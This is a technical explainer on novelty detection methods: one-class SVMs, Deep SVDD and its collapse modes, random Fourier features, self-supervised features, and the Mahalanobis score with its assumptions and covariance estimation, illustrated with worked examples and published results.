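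A ν of 0.8 is also much higher than usual. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015) used 0.03 in all its benchmarks, with an unsupervised rule for the width, and the 2025 study with negative examples tried nothing above 0.2. Setting ν to 0.8 allows the detector to reject up to 80% of its own training images, and on a large sample it would come close to doing so. The search did not penalize this because it selected ν by AUROC, which ignores the threshold. When ν is chosen this way, it no longer estimates the outlier share and only controls how many training points contribute to the score. For NovelCraft+, the SVM was fitted to 10,000 images, so each weight was capped at 0.000125, a quarter more than an equal share, and at least 8,000 images had to be support vectors. The result is close to a kernel density estimate that leaves out some of the most typical images.

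The one-class SVM also scales poorly with the size of the dataset, so Feeney and colleagues limited the fit to 10,000 images. The similarity matrix for 10,000 images has 100 million entries, while the matrix for all of NovelCraft+ would have more than 15 billion. Approximations such as random Fourier features avoid building the matrix. With the exact kernel, the detector must also compare every new image with each of the 8,000 or more support vectors.

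## Learning or borrowing features for a one-class SVM

"Deep one-class SVM" can mean two things. The first is a kernel one-class SVM fitted to the features of a frozen network, as Feeney and colleagues did with VGG-16. The second is a network trained from the start to gather normal examples in a small region, often without a kernel. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, call these designs "mixed" and "fully deep". Only the first is post-hoc. According to Perera, Oza and Patel (2021), in *One-Class Classification*, most one-class methods for images since 2017 either put a classical detector on deep features or learn the features and the detector together.

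### Deep SVDD and hypersphere collapse

Ruff and colleagues' own method, Deep SVDD, keeps the enclosing ball of SVDD but replaces the kernel's fixed map Φ with a neural network φ, whose weights W are trainable. For n normal training images, the simpler of its two versions is:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²

The first term is the mean squared distance between the network's outputs and a centre c. The second is weight decay, which keeps the weights Wₗ of each layer small. The novelty score of a new image is its squared distance from c.

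The other version has an explicit radius R:

minimise R² + (1/νn) Σᵢ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² − R²) + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²

Here ν plays the same role as in the kernel method. Increasing R² by a small amount raises the objective by that amount and lowers it by 1/(νn) times that amount for each image outside the ball, so at the optimum at most νn training images are outside. Training uses gradient descent on small batches, so the computation grows linearly with the number of images, and the finished detector stores no training data.

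To place all normal images near c, the network has to learn what they have in common, and a novel image that lacks those features should land further away. But the objective contains no novel images, and a network that outputs c for every input brings the first term to its minimum of zero. The ball then shrinks to a point, normal and novel images all score zero, and AUROC is 50%. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse. They identified three ways it can happen and added a constraint to prevent each one.

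If training can move the centre c, it can reduce the whole objective to zero by setting all the weights to zero. The network then outputs the same vector for every input, and c moves to that vector. Ruff and colleagues therefore fix c in advance, at the mean output of the initial network on some training images. A ReLU network without bias terms outputs the zero vector when its weights are zero, so c must be nonzero. The first term of the objective at zero weights is then ‖c‖², which is positive.

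Bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its result, also let a network map every input to c. A layer with zero weights outputs only its biases, and later layers can turn that constant into c. Deep SVDD networks therefore have no bias terms.

Bounded activation functions can let a network recreate the effect of bias terms after they have been removed. Suppose a unit's output cannot exceed 1, and one of its inputs is positive for every training image. A large weight on that input pushes the output close to 1 for all of them, and the next layer can use this near-constant as a bias. ReLU is safer because it has no upper limit, and a constant output at its lower limit of zero cannot act as a bias.

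Even with these constraints, the objective still falls whenever the network discards a difference between normal images, including one that would have set a novel image apart. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) argues that Deep SVDD can still collapse under certain conditions, and *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes how to prevent collapse as a recurring question for the whole family of methods.

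Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs. They took each class in turn as normal and the other nine as novel. On MNIST, the simpler version of Deep SVDD had an AUROC of 94.8% averaged over the ten classes, against 91.3% for a kernel one-class SVM on pixels compressed by principal component analysis. On CIFAR-10, both averaged 64.8%, so training a network for the task brought no overall gain. The comparison slightly favoured the SVM, because Ruff and colleagues chose its γ using a tenth of the test samples. The SVM did better on frogs, at 74.7% against 67.7%, which Ruff and colleagues linked to the similar overall colouring of frog pictures.

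### Random Fourier features and joint training

The size of the similarity matrix makes exact kernel training slow on large datasets. Nguyen and Ngo (2018), in *Scalable and Interpretable One-class SVMs with Deep Learning and Random Fourier Features*, give the complexity as O(n²), so doubling the number of images quadruples the work. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries and takes about 20 gigabytes in double precision. Even more computation is needed if the network is still training, because every change to its features changes the whole matrix.

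Random Fourier features avoid the matrix by approximating the kernel's infinite-dimensional map with a short list of cosines and sines. Draw m random vectors ω₁ to ωₘ, with each entry from a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 2γ, and define

z(x) = (1/√m) [cos(ω₁·x), …, cos(ωₘ·x), sin(ω₁·x), …, sin(ωₘ·x)].

Since cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b), the dot product of two such vectors is

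z(x)·z(y) = (1/m) Σⱼ cos(ωⱼ·(x − y)).

The average of cos(ω·(x − y)) over all possible draws of ω is exactly exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), the RBF kernel. A linear one-class SVM on the vectors z(x) therefore approximates the kernel version. With m = 500, the table for 50,000 images has 50 million entries, a fiftieth as many as the kernel matrix. The fitted detector is a weight vector of 1,000 numbers plus a threshold.

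The approximation has a random error, with a standard deviation of (1 − k²)/√(2m) for two vectors whose true similarity is k. At m = 500 this is zero for identical vectors and about 0.03 for very different ones. In the earlier example with training points −1, 0 and 1 and γ = 1, the value 3 had a weighted similarity of 0.0075. The approximate detector would still reject it, because the threshold was 0.483, but chance would largely determine whether 3 or 4 scored as more novel. With a narrow kernel in high dimensions, where nearly all similarities are tiny, the same error could make the whole ranking unreliable.

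Nguyen and Ngo combined this approximation with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from it. With hᵢ for the code of input i and L for the reconstruction error, their objective is:

minimise βL + ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σᵢ max(0, ρ − w·z(hᵢ))

Everything after βL is the one-class SVM's primal problem, with the slack written out. Gradient descent adjusts the autoencoder, w and ρ together, and n becomes the batch size. Minimizing the SVM part alone would lead to collapse, as in Deep SVDD. The SVM part's optimal value is minus half the weighted average similarity between codes, which is lowest, at −½, when all codes are identical. The reconstruction error prevents this, because no decoder can rebuild different inputs from one code. Nguyen and Ngo weighted this error heavily, setting β to 1,000 or 10,000.

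On ForestCover, Nguyen and Ngo's largest dataset, with 54 features and over half a million records, joint training took about 20 seconds and reached an AUROC of 94.9%. A kernel one-class SVM on the raw features took about 600 seconds and reached 93.0%. An SVM on codes from a separately trained autoencoder reached only 79.0%, but this was a weak baseline. Nguyen and Ngo trained the separate autoencoder for only as many epochs as the joint model, and its codes did worse than the raw input on four of the five real datasets. On MNIST, with the digit 4 as normal, the standard joint model reached 81.2%, below the 83.0% of the SVM on raw pixels. A convolutional version reached 85.6% but took about an hour to train, compared with two seconds for the SVM on raw pixels. These results are convincing evidence that joint training is faster on large datasets, but less convincing evidence that it learns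 better features.

### Training the features first

Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-Class Classification*, went back to two separate steps, but with better features. They again treated one class as normal and the rest as novel, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, and photographs of cats and dogs. In a fifth test, on CelebA, they treated faces without glasses as normal and faces with glasses as novel.

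For most of the comparison, they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the normal class alone, using tasks that need no labels. In rotation prediction, the network learns to tell whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In contrastive learning, it learns to match two altered copies of the same image among copies of other images. As the borrowed alternative, they used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They divided each feature vector by its length and fitted either a one-class SVM with an RBF kernel or a kernel density estimate. The mean AUROCs, in per cent, were:

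| Features | One-class SVM | Density estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 with random weights | 66.5 | 65.9 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 84.0 | 83.7 |
| Contrastive learning | 86.9 | 86.8 |
| Rotation prediction | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| Contrastive learning with distribution augmentation | 89.9 | 89.8 |

The choice of features changed the mean by 23 points, while the choice between these two detectors changed it by about one point at most. The detectors scored so similarly because Sohn and colleagues kept scikit-learn's default of ν = 0.5. With 5,000 normal images, that caps each image's weight at 0.0004, twice what it would be if all were weighted equally, and makes at least half the images support vectors. The SVM is then close to the density estimate it becomes at ν = 1.

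A single Gaussian, whose density ranks inputs by Mahalanobis distance from the mean, did about as well as the SVM. On the best features it scored 92.0% on CIFAR-10, against 92.5% for the SVM. On CelebA it did much better, with 90.6% against 84.5%. That gap barely affects the mean score in the table because Sohn and colleagues weighted each dataset by its number of classes, which gives CelebA 1/43 of the weight and CIFAR-100 20/43.

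They did change γ, to ten times scikit-learn's "scale" default. For vectors of length 1 the default is at least 1, so their γ was at least 10. Two vectors 30 degrees apart then have a similarity of at most 0.07, and two at a right angle have practically none. The score therefore depends on close neighbours, and refitting the SVM with the default γ gives a noticeably different detector.

Replacing the RBF kernel with a linear one lowered the mean least on the best features, from 89.9% to 86.7%, compared with a drop from 84.0% to 70.9% on ImageNet features. Earlier work had used the rotation classifier's own confidence as the novelty score, which gave 83.1%. A density estimate on the same network's features gave 86.6%.

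On Fashion-MNIST, the best contrastive features gave 94.8%, a modest improvement over the 89.8% from an SVM on features from a network with random weights. Sohn and colleagues chose the learning rate, batch size and other training settings using 500 normal and 500 novel CIFAR-10 images. They reused those settings on the other datasets, so the results there are more reliable evidence than the CIFAR-10 result.

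### Why evenly spread features hide novelty

Ordinary contrastive learning did slightly worse than rotation prediction here, although it was the stronger method for learning to tell many classes apart. This is because its loss falls as the vectors of an image's two altered copies move closer to each other and farther from the vectors of every other image in the batch. When the training images are all frogs, training therefore pushes the vectors of different frogs apart.

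As the batch grows, the optimum approaches an even spread over the whole sphere of unit-length vectors. With an even spread, no region is empty and every direction has the same number of frogs around it at every angle. The one-class SVM's weighted similarity g(x) is therefore the same everywhere for any γ, so an apple gets the same score as a frog.

Sohn and colleagues measured how uniform the learned vectors were by comparing them with random points spread evenly over the sphere. They first examined the output of the projection head, a small extra network that the contrastive loss is applied to and that is usually discarded after training. With large batches, this output was close to uniform and AUROC was only slightly above chance. Across models, the logarithm of the distance from uniformity had a correlation of 0.914 with AUROC. For detectors on the layer before the head, which they used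 in the main comparison, the correlation was 0.774.

Smaller batches help, with a batch size of 32 working best, but below 16 the features became poor. The other remedy, distribution augmentation, adds rotated copies of the training images and treats each copy as a separate image to push away. Images of upright and rotated frogs then share the sphere, so the upright ones take up less of it. With ships as the normal class, this raised the SVM's AUROC from 86.0% to 96.5%. For birds it added only 0.4 points, and for one of the 20 CIFAR-100 groups AUROC fell from 77.0% to 73.4%.

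### Adapting a pretrained network to one class

An engineer can also start from a pretrained network and adjust it to the normal class. In *Learning Deep Features for One-Class Classification*, Perera and Patel (2018) looked for features that place images of the normal class close together (compactness) and images of different classes far apart (descriptiveness). Features from an ImageNet classifier are likely to be descriptive, because the network learned to separate a thousand classes, but that training does not guarantee that images of normal chairs, for example, lie close together.

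Perera and Patel trained only the last four layers of the network, using the loss l_D + 0.1 × l_C. The descriptiveness loss l_D is the usual classification error on labelled ImageNet images. The compactness loss l_C is, up to a constant, the variance of the network's outputs over a batch of normal images. Without l_D, the weights of the learned filters went to zero and the network gave the same output for every input. Training on the labelled images prevents this collapse, which Deep SVDD prevents by fixing the centre and restricting the network.

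They compared the adapted features with frozen ones on three tasks: spotting odd-looking objects such as abnormal chairs, telling one class of the Caltech-256 dataset from the other 255, and recognising a phone's owner by face. The AUROCs with VGG-16, in per cent, were:

| Task | Frozen, one-class SVM | Frozen, nearest neighbour | Adapted, nearest neighbour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal objects | 84.7 | 84.7 | 95.6 |
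| Caltech-256 | 90.2 | 89.7 | 98.1 |
| Phone owner's face | 75.1 | 74.8 | 81.0 |

Perera and Patel did not run a one-class SVM on the adapted features, but the two frozen columns are so close that the gain must come almost entirely from the features. The gain also depends on the reference images, since the AUROC on the abnormal objects fell to 91.8% when photographs of places replaced ImageNet as the reference set. The method needs a separately adapted network for each normal class, which is a lot of work for a system that already has a good classifier.

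### One-class SVMs on current pretrained models

In Sohn and colleagues' experiments, features learned from the normal class clearly beat borrowed ones. On CIFAR-10, the one-class SVM had an AUROC of 92.5% with the best self-supervised features and 80.0% with features from an ImageNet ResNet-50. Better pretrained networks have since closed much of that gap. In *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) ran twelve detectors on features from a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. They left the one-class SVM out of their main comparison but included kernel PCA, another kernel method. On CIFAR-10, kernel PCA had an AUROC of 75.1% with the ResNet and 90.5% with the transformer, and the best detector reached 94.2%. Their fitting data contained unlabelled anomalies, whereas Sohn and colleagues' main tests used clean data.

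Borrowed features have an advantage over features learned from one class, because the pretraining data may contain the classes that the test treats as novel. Sohn and colleagues gave this overlap as the reason ImageNet features did well on some of their datasets. Newer features can do worse than older ones. On SVHN's house numbers, kernel PCA scored 65.7% with the ResNet and 56.5% with the transformer.

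Other recent work is consistent with the CIFAR-10 result. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) found that a linear classifier's ImageNet accuracy on a pretrained model's features accounted for 91% of the variation in anomaly detection performance between models. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reported that a Mahalanobis score without labels had a mean AUROC of 97.5% on frozen features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and 99.0% on those from a DINOv3 model of the same size class. These AUROCs are for telling whole datasets apart, which is easier than separating classes within one dataset. A one-class SVM would probably benefit from the same features, but neither result comes from one.

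One-class SVMs fitted to current models have produced less impressive results. *NetVAD* (Fürst, Levi and Steindl, 2026) used a model pretrained on computer network traffic to detect attacks in such traffic. On the ToN-IoT dataset, its one-class SVMs reached a macro F1 of only 45.8 to 61.2%. Macro F1 balances precision and recall, and counts rare categories as much as common ones. The SVMs scored below an isolation forest, which scores points by how easily random splits separate them, while a detector trained on the pretrained model's embeddings reached 96%. An older one-class SVM result on the same dataset, an F1 of 91%, came from a model whose inputs included IP addresses and ports, so it may have learned which machines the attackers used.

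Here too, training the SVM took so much computation that Fürst and colleagues could not fit it to all their data and used 25,000 samples. *Decomposing one-class support vector machine into an ensemble* (2026) proposes replacing the SVM with many small ones, each trained on a single example, to reduce this computation.

Researchers have also applied the method to language models. *Conversational Context Classification* (2026) fits one-class SVMs to the hidden states of large language models to recognise the context of a conversation. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) uses a one-class SVM to find malicious rules in a collection that a language model retrieves from. It trains the SVM on only 60 legitimate rules, each represented by a standardised text embedding of 768 numbers, with ν = 0.2 and γ = 0.1.

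A γ of 0.1 is probably far too large. If the features were standardised in the usual way, to a variance of 1, the average squared distance between two of the 60 rules is about 1,560, which gives a similarity of about 10⁻⁶⁸. Unless many of the rules are near-duplicates, each is similar only to itself, and the SVM accepts little beyond exact copies of its training examples. This might be enough to detect tampering with a fixed list, but the detector would also flag nearly every legitimate rule added later. scikit-learn's "auto" setting would make γ 0.0013 and give the same pair a similarity of 0.13.

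## The class-conditional Mahalanobis score

The Mahalanobis score measures how far a feature vector lies from the centre of a class, relative to how much that class varies in the same direction. This scale is estimated from the data, so there is no kernel width to set. P. C. Mahalanobis introduced the distance in 1936, prompted by the problem of comparing skull measurements. In 2018, Lee and colleagues used it to detect novel inputs to neural networks.

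### From one feature to many

With a single feature, the squared Mahalanobis distance is (x − μ)²/σ², the squared number of standard deviations between x and the mean. A value 2 units above the mean scores 4 if the standard deviation is 1, and 100 if it is 0.2. When several features vary independently, the squared distance is the sum of their individual terms.

Correlated features need more care. Etherington (2019), in *Mahalanobis distances and ecological niche modelling*, describes an imaginary species that does best at 25 °C and 100 mm of rain. The standard deviations are 3 °C and 25 mm, and the two variables have a correlation of 0.8, so the species' warmer sites also tend to be wetter. Compare a site at 28 °C and 125 mm with one at 28 °C and 75 mm. Each is one standard deviation from the mean on both variables, and adding the squared terms gives 2 for both. But the second site is warm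 and dry, which is a rare combination for this species. The full formula takes this into account:

d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

From here on, Σ is the covariance matrix, not a summation sign. Its diagonal entries are the variances, 9 and 625, and its other two entries are both the covariance, 60. The formula gives 1.1 for the warm, wet site and 10 for the warm, dry one.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ amounts to rotating the data onto uncorrelated axes and dividing by the variance along each. If yᵢ is the position of x − μ along axis i and λᵢ is the variance there, then

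d²(x) = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_D²/λ_D.

Dividing each variable in the example by its standard deviation gives a variance of 1.8 along the axis where both variables rise together and 0.2 along the axis where one rises as the other falls. The two sites are both √2 from the centre, one on each axis, so their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2/1.8 ≈ 1.1 and 2/0.2 = 10. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) uses the same decomposition to show that directions with little variance get the most weight, which also makes the score sensitive to errors in estimating those variances.

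d² depends on the number of features but, unlike the RBF kernel, not on their scale. For Gaussian data with D features, as Etherington explains, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with D degrees of freedom. Its mean is D and its standard deviation is √(2D), so a typical vector of 512 features scores about 512 ± 32. A score of 100 would be extremely high with 10 features but unusually low with 512, so a threshold chosen for one network does not carry over to a network with a different D.

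### The 2018 algorithm

Lee and colleagues model the feature vectors of each class as a Gaussian cloud with its own mean and a covariance matrix that all the classes share. Fitting takes two steps:

μₖ = the average of h(xᵢ) over the training images of class k

Σ = the average of (h(xᵢ) − μ)(h(xᵢ) − μ)ᵀ over all training images, where μ is the mean of image i's own class

The novelty score of a new image is its squared distance to the nearest class mean:

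S(x) = minₖ (h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ)

Lee and colleagues negate the distance and call the result a confidence score. Negating it only reverses the ranking. The method needs class labels only for fitting.

Each image's deviation is measured from its own class mean, so the gap between frogs and trucks does not inflate Σ. For CIFAR-10 with 512 features, the detector consists of ten means (5,120 numbers) and a symmetric matrix with 131,328 distinct entries. All 50,000 training images contribute to that matrix, whereas a separate matrix for each class would use only 5,000. After fitting, the engineer can discard the training vectors, but a kernel one-class SVM has to keep its support vectors, often thousands of them.

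Sharing Σ also makes ranking images by S the same as ranking them by their highest density under any class. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is −½d² minus a constant that depends only on Σ, so the constant is the same for every class. With separate matrices the constants would differ, and the nearest class would not always have the highest density.

The same quantities let a system add a class without retraining the network. If a person labels a batch of flagged images as apples, their mean becomes the eleventh mean, and the new Σ is 10/11 of the old one plus 1/11 of the apples' covariance. Lee and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, starting with half the classes and adding the rest one at a time. On a measure that balances accuracy on old and new classes, assigning images to the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance scored 40.0%, compared with 32.9% for Euclidean distance and 32.7% for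 a softmax layer updated at each stage.

### From Gaussian classes to softmax

The case for Gaussian clouds rests on Gaussian discriminant analysis, a classical method that fits a Gaussian to each class and then obtains class probabilities from Bayes' rule. Let βₖ be the share of images in class k and dₖ² the squared distance from h to its mean. With a shared covariance, the probability of class k given h is proportional to βₖ exp(−½dₖ²). Multiplying out the square gives

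−½dₖ² = −½hᵀΣ⁻¹h + μₖᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ.

The first term on the right is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. What remains is linear in h. The result is exactly a softmax over the logits zₖ = wₖ·h + bₖ, with

wₖ = Σ⁻¹μₖ and bₖ = −½μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ + ln βₖ.

If each class had its own covariance, the first term would differ between classes and the logits would be quadratic. With a shared covariance, Gaussian classes produce probabilities of the same form as those from a network's final layer. From this, Lee and colleagues inferred that the features of a network trained with softmax "might also follow" such a distribution.

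The inference is invalid because Gaussian classes with a shared covariance imply softmax probabilities, but the converse is false. The lecture notes for Stanford's machine-learning course CS229 give a counterexample with counts. Suppose a single feature follows a Poisson distribution in each of two equally common classes, with a mean of 2 in one and 8 in the other. At a count of x, the log-odds of the second class are x ln 4 − 6. This is linear in x, so a softmax classifier can represent the class probabilities exactly. Yet neither class is Gaussian, and their variances, 2 and 8, differ.

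Class probabilities depend only on the ratios between class densities at h. Multiplying every class density by the same positive function of h, then rescaling each to integrate to 1, changes these ratios only by constants, which the biases bₖ can absorb. The classifier stays as good as before, although the data may now be dense where they used to be sparse. The term that cancelled, −½hᵀΣ⁻¹h, is part of what training on labels leaves undetermined, but a novelty detector needs it to assess whether h is plausible for any class.

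As evidence for their assumption, Lee and colleagues measured how accurately the nearest class mean predicts an image's class. With a ResNet on CIFAR-10, it was right for 94.1% of test images, against 93.6% for the softmax layer. The gap was wider for a DenseNet (another convolutional network) on CIFAR-100, at 74.0% against 77.6%, and for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, at 63.3% against 68.7%. Even the close match on CIFAR-10 is weak support, because accuracy depends on where the boundaries between classes lie and not on how quickly each class's density falls with distance from its mean.

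Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, called the assumption that classes share a covariance implausible, because the features of softmax classifiers tend to fan out from the origin. They concluded that the score works well instead because it uses information that is of little use for classification.

### Two classes and two novel points

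A small example shows how that can happen. Two equally common classes have means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). They share a covariance matrix in which the two features are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. Point A is at (0, 0), halfway between the two means. Point B is at (3, 1), directly above the second mean. Point C, at (2, 0.2), is an ordinary member of the second class, one standard deviation from its mean on each feature.

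| Point | Distance to nearest mean | d² to first mean | d² to second mean | Mahalanobis score | Softmax confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (0, 0) | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| B (3, 1) | 1 | 61 | 25 | 25 | over 99.9999% |
| C (2, 0.2) | 1.02 | 26 | 2 | 2 | 99.9994% |

By ordinary distance, A is by far the most unusual point, and B is slightly closer to a class mean than C is. The Mahalanobis score rates B as much more unusual than A, because B is five standard deviations out along a feature that barely varies, while A is three standard deviations out along the other feature.

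The last column uses the formulas for wₖ and bₖ. The weight vectors are (−3, 0) and (3, 0), so the log-odds are 6 times the first feature and don't depend on the second. Softmax confidence therefore detects A, which could belong to either class, but it is higher for B than for C. The Mahalanobis score detects both A and B.

In two dimensions, the chance that a Gaussian vector has a d² above s is exp(−s/2). The 95% point is 5.99, as listed in LibreTexts' *Table of Chi-square critical values*, and both A and B exceed it. About 1.1% of a class's own members score 9 or more against their mean, and about four in a million score 25 or more. With 5.99 as the threshold, the accepted region is two flat ellipses that extend 2.45 either side of each mean along the first feature and 0.49 along the second. The space between the classes is outside both ellipses, whereas a wide RBF kernel would have rated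 it the most normal. A detector with a single mean for all the data would also rate it as normal, since that mean would be at A.

The chi-squared cut-off is exact only if the features are Gaussian and the true mean and covariance are known. Ohemeng and Sheldon (2026), in *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data*, ran a Mahalanobis detector directly on 96 simulated plant measurements and set its threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. The measured rate was 0.98%, but there were only 302 normal samples, so this was at most three false alarms. The detector flagged 96.6% of the accident samples. When Ohemeng and Sheldon made the sensor readings drift by up to half a standard deviation, as an attacker might, it flagged only 1.5% of the samples, slightly more than its false-alarm rate.

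### The input step and the layer sum

The method that Lee and colleagues recommended has two further parts. The first changes the image slightly before scoring it. The detector finds the nearest class mean, computes the gradient of the squared distance with respect to every pixel, and moves each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that reduces the distance:

x̂ = x − ε sign(∇ₓ S(x))

It then scores x̂ instead of x. The change from x to x̂ reverses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that moves each pixel in the direction that increases a classifier's error. Lee and colleagues adapted the idea from ODIN, a detector proposed shortly before by Shiyu Liang and two colleagues. ODIN divides the logits by a constant called the temperature, changes the pixels slightly to raise the largest softmax share, and flags the image if that share is still low.

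The step lowers the score of every image, so it isn't obvious why it should help. To first order, the score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so the scores of ID and novel images move apart only if this sum is larger for ID images. In the two-class example, if we treat the features themselves as the input and set ε = 0.01, the score of B falls by 0.50 and that of C by only 0.12, which narrows the gap between them. Any benefit on photographs must therefore come from how the encoder responds to small changes in the pixels. Lee and colleagues support the step with experiments but offer no theory for it.

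The second addition combines scores from several layers. At the end of each block of the network, Lee and colleagues average every feature map over the image, which leaves one number per map, and fit separate class means and a separate shared covariance to these vectors. With Sₗ for the score at layer l, the final score is

α₁S₁(x) + α₂S₂(x) + … + α_L S_L(x).

The layers need weights partly because they differ in width. ID scores are around 64 for a layer with 64 features and around 512 for one with 512, so a plain sum would mostly reflect the widest layers. Lee and colleagues obtained the weights from a logistic regression trained to separate ID images from negative examples, which can give an uninformative layer a weight near zero. With both additions, the detector perturbs the image separately for each layer, so each new image needs a backward pass and another forward pass per layer.

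The step size ε and the layer weights must both be chosen. Lee and colleagues tried eleven values of ε from 0 to 0.2, where 0 means no step. In their main experiments, they tuned ε and the weights on images from each novel test set. In the alternative without novel examples, they used FGSM-perturbed copies of ID images instead.

### The contribution of each part

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of each addition using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the novel data. They also used SVHN images for tuning. The middle column gives 100% minus FPR95, the share of SVHN images flagged when the detector accepts 95% of ID images.

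| Detector | SVHN images flagged | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| Mahalanobis with input step | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Mahalanobis with layer sum | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The plain score clearly beat softmax confidence but lost to ODIN by 32 points. Either addition alone was enough to beat ODIN, and using both gained only another four or five points. On the same test, Kamoi and Kobayashi report an AUROC of 89.3% for Euclidean distance from the mean, about the same as softmax confidence, so scaling by the covariance raised AUROC by between four and five points.

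The comparison favored ODIN, because its temperature and step size had been chosen with SVHN images, while the plain Mahalanobis score has nothing to tune. When Lee and colleagues tuned ODIN on FGSM copies instead, it flagged only 40.3% of SVHN images, fewer than the plain score's 54.5%, and its AUROC dropped to 86.5%. With the same tuning, the full Mahalanobis method flagged 75.8%, down from 96.4%. On this test, then, the plain score was better than ODIN for someone with no examples of the novel inputs to expect, and the full method's additions still improved detection.

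How much the full method depended on novel examples varied widely. With LSUN, a dataset of photographed scenes, as the novel data, replacing novel examples with FGSM copies lowered the share flagged only from 98.9% to 98.1% for the CIFAR-10 ResNet, but from 90.9% to 56.6% for the CIFAR-100 ResNet. A developer without novel examples could not have known in advance how large the drop would be.

### The plain score in later work

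Most later studies use the plain last-layer score. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier and *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* both define "Mahalanobis" as the distance to the nearest class mean with a shared covariance, with no input step or layer sum. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes even the 2018 method as a distance fitted to penultimate-layer features. The 96.4% above is therefore little guide to the performance of the detector called "Mahalanobis" in a recent table. The plain score suits current benchmarks, which often forbid tuning on the novel test classes, and it needs only one forward pass.

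*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) applies the plain score to a classifier of electrical recordings from the brain. The score did better than the study's other detectors for classifiers on recordings with resampling, shuffled channels or a different reference electrode. The study estimates the class means and the covariance from held-out ID recordings, not from the training set. This avoids the effect of neural collapse on the training features but leaves less data for estimating the covariance.

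Some recent papers still combine distances from several layers. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) runs both versions and learns the layer weights from FGSM images, as in the 2018 alternative that needs no novel examples. *TrustMix* (2026) uses no weights and averages the distances from several blocks, each measured from a single mean for all the training data. It reports that in deeper networks this gives a better signal than the last layer alone. The average needs no negative examples, but blocks with more features have larger distances, so they count for more.

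Another extension, by Kim and Yoon, uses the distances to all the classes instead of only the smallest. An ID image is usually close to one class mean and far from the rest, so its distances tend to have a higher variance across classes than those of a novel image. Their detector, MahaVar, adds this variance to a Mahalanobis score on L2-normalised features. It had the best AUROC and FPR95 of all the methods they compared, averaged over three ImageNet networks.

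In the two-class example, the variance term would help detect A, whose distances are both 9, but not B. B's distances of 25 and 61 differ by more than C's 2 and 26, so by this measure B looks more normal than C, an ordinary member of the class. The variance term adds back the information that softmax confidence uses, because with a shared covariance and equally common classes, the difference between two class distances is −2 times the difference between the corresponding logits. B therefore still has to be detected by its distance to the nearest mean.

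## Estimating the covariance matrix

The true covariance matrix of a network's features is unknown, so the detector estimates it from a finite number of images. The axes and variances in the earlier sum y₁²/λ₁ + … + y_D²/λ_D are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of Σ. Because the score divides by the eigenvalues, a small error in one of the smallest can change the score a great deal.

The earlier two-class example had variances of 1 and 0.04. If both estimates are too low by 0.02, point A, three units from its nearest mean along the first feature, scores 9.2 instead of 9, and point B, one unit out along the second feature, scores 50 instead of 25. Errors in opposite directions do not cancel out in the scores. Estimates of 0.02 and 0.06 average to the correct 0.04, but they give B scores of 50 and 16.7, which average about 33 instead of 25.

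### One matrix or one per class

CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. After the class mean is subtracted, their feature vectors span at most 499 dimensions. With 512 features, the covariance matrix of a single class has at least 13 zero eigenvalues, so it has no inverse. Pooling the mean-subtracted vectors from all 100 classes gives 50,000 samples, or about 98 per feature.

ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, and a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features. A covariance matrix estimated from one class therefore has more than 760 zero eigenvalues on average, while the pooled matrix is estimated from 1.28 million images, about 625 per feature.

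Pooling distorts scores when classes differ in shape. Suppose that along some feature a compact class has a variance of 0.04 and a broad class of the same size has a variance of 1. The pooled variance is 0.52. An input one unit from the compact class's mean is five of that class's standard deviations away. The class's own variance would add 25 to the input's score, but the pooled variance adds only 1.9. If this were the only feature, a threshold that flagged 5% of all ID inputs would flag 10% of the broad class and almost none of the compact one. A novel input near the compact class would be flagged only if it were more than eight of that class's standard deviations from its mean.

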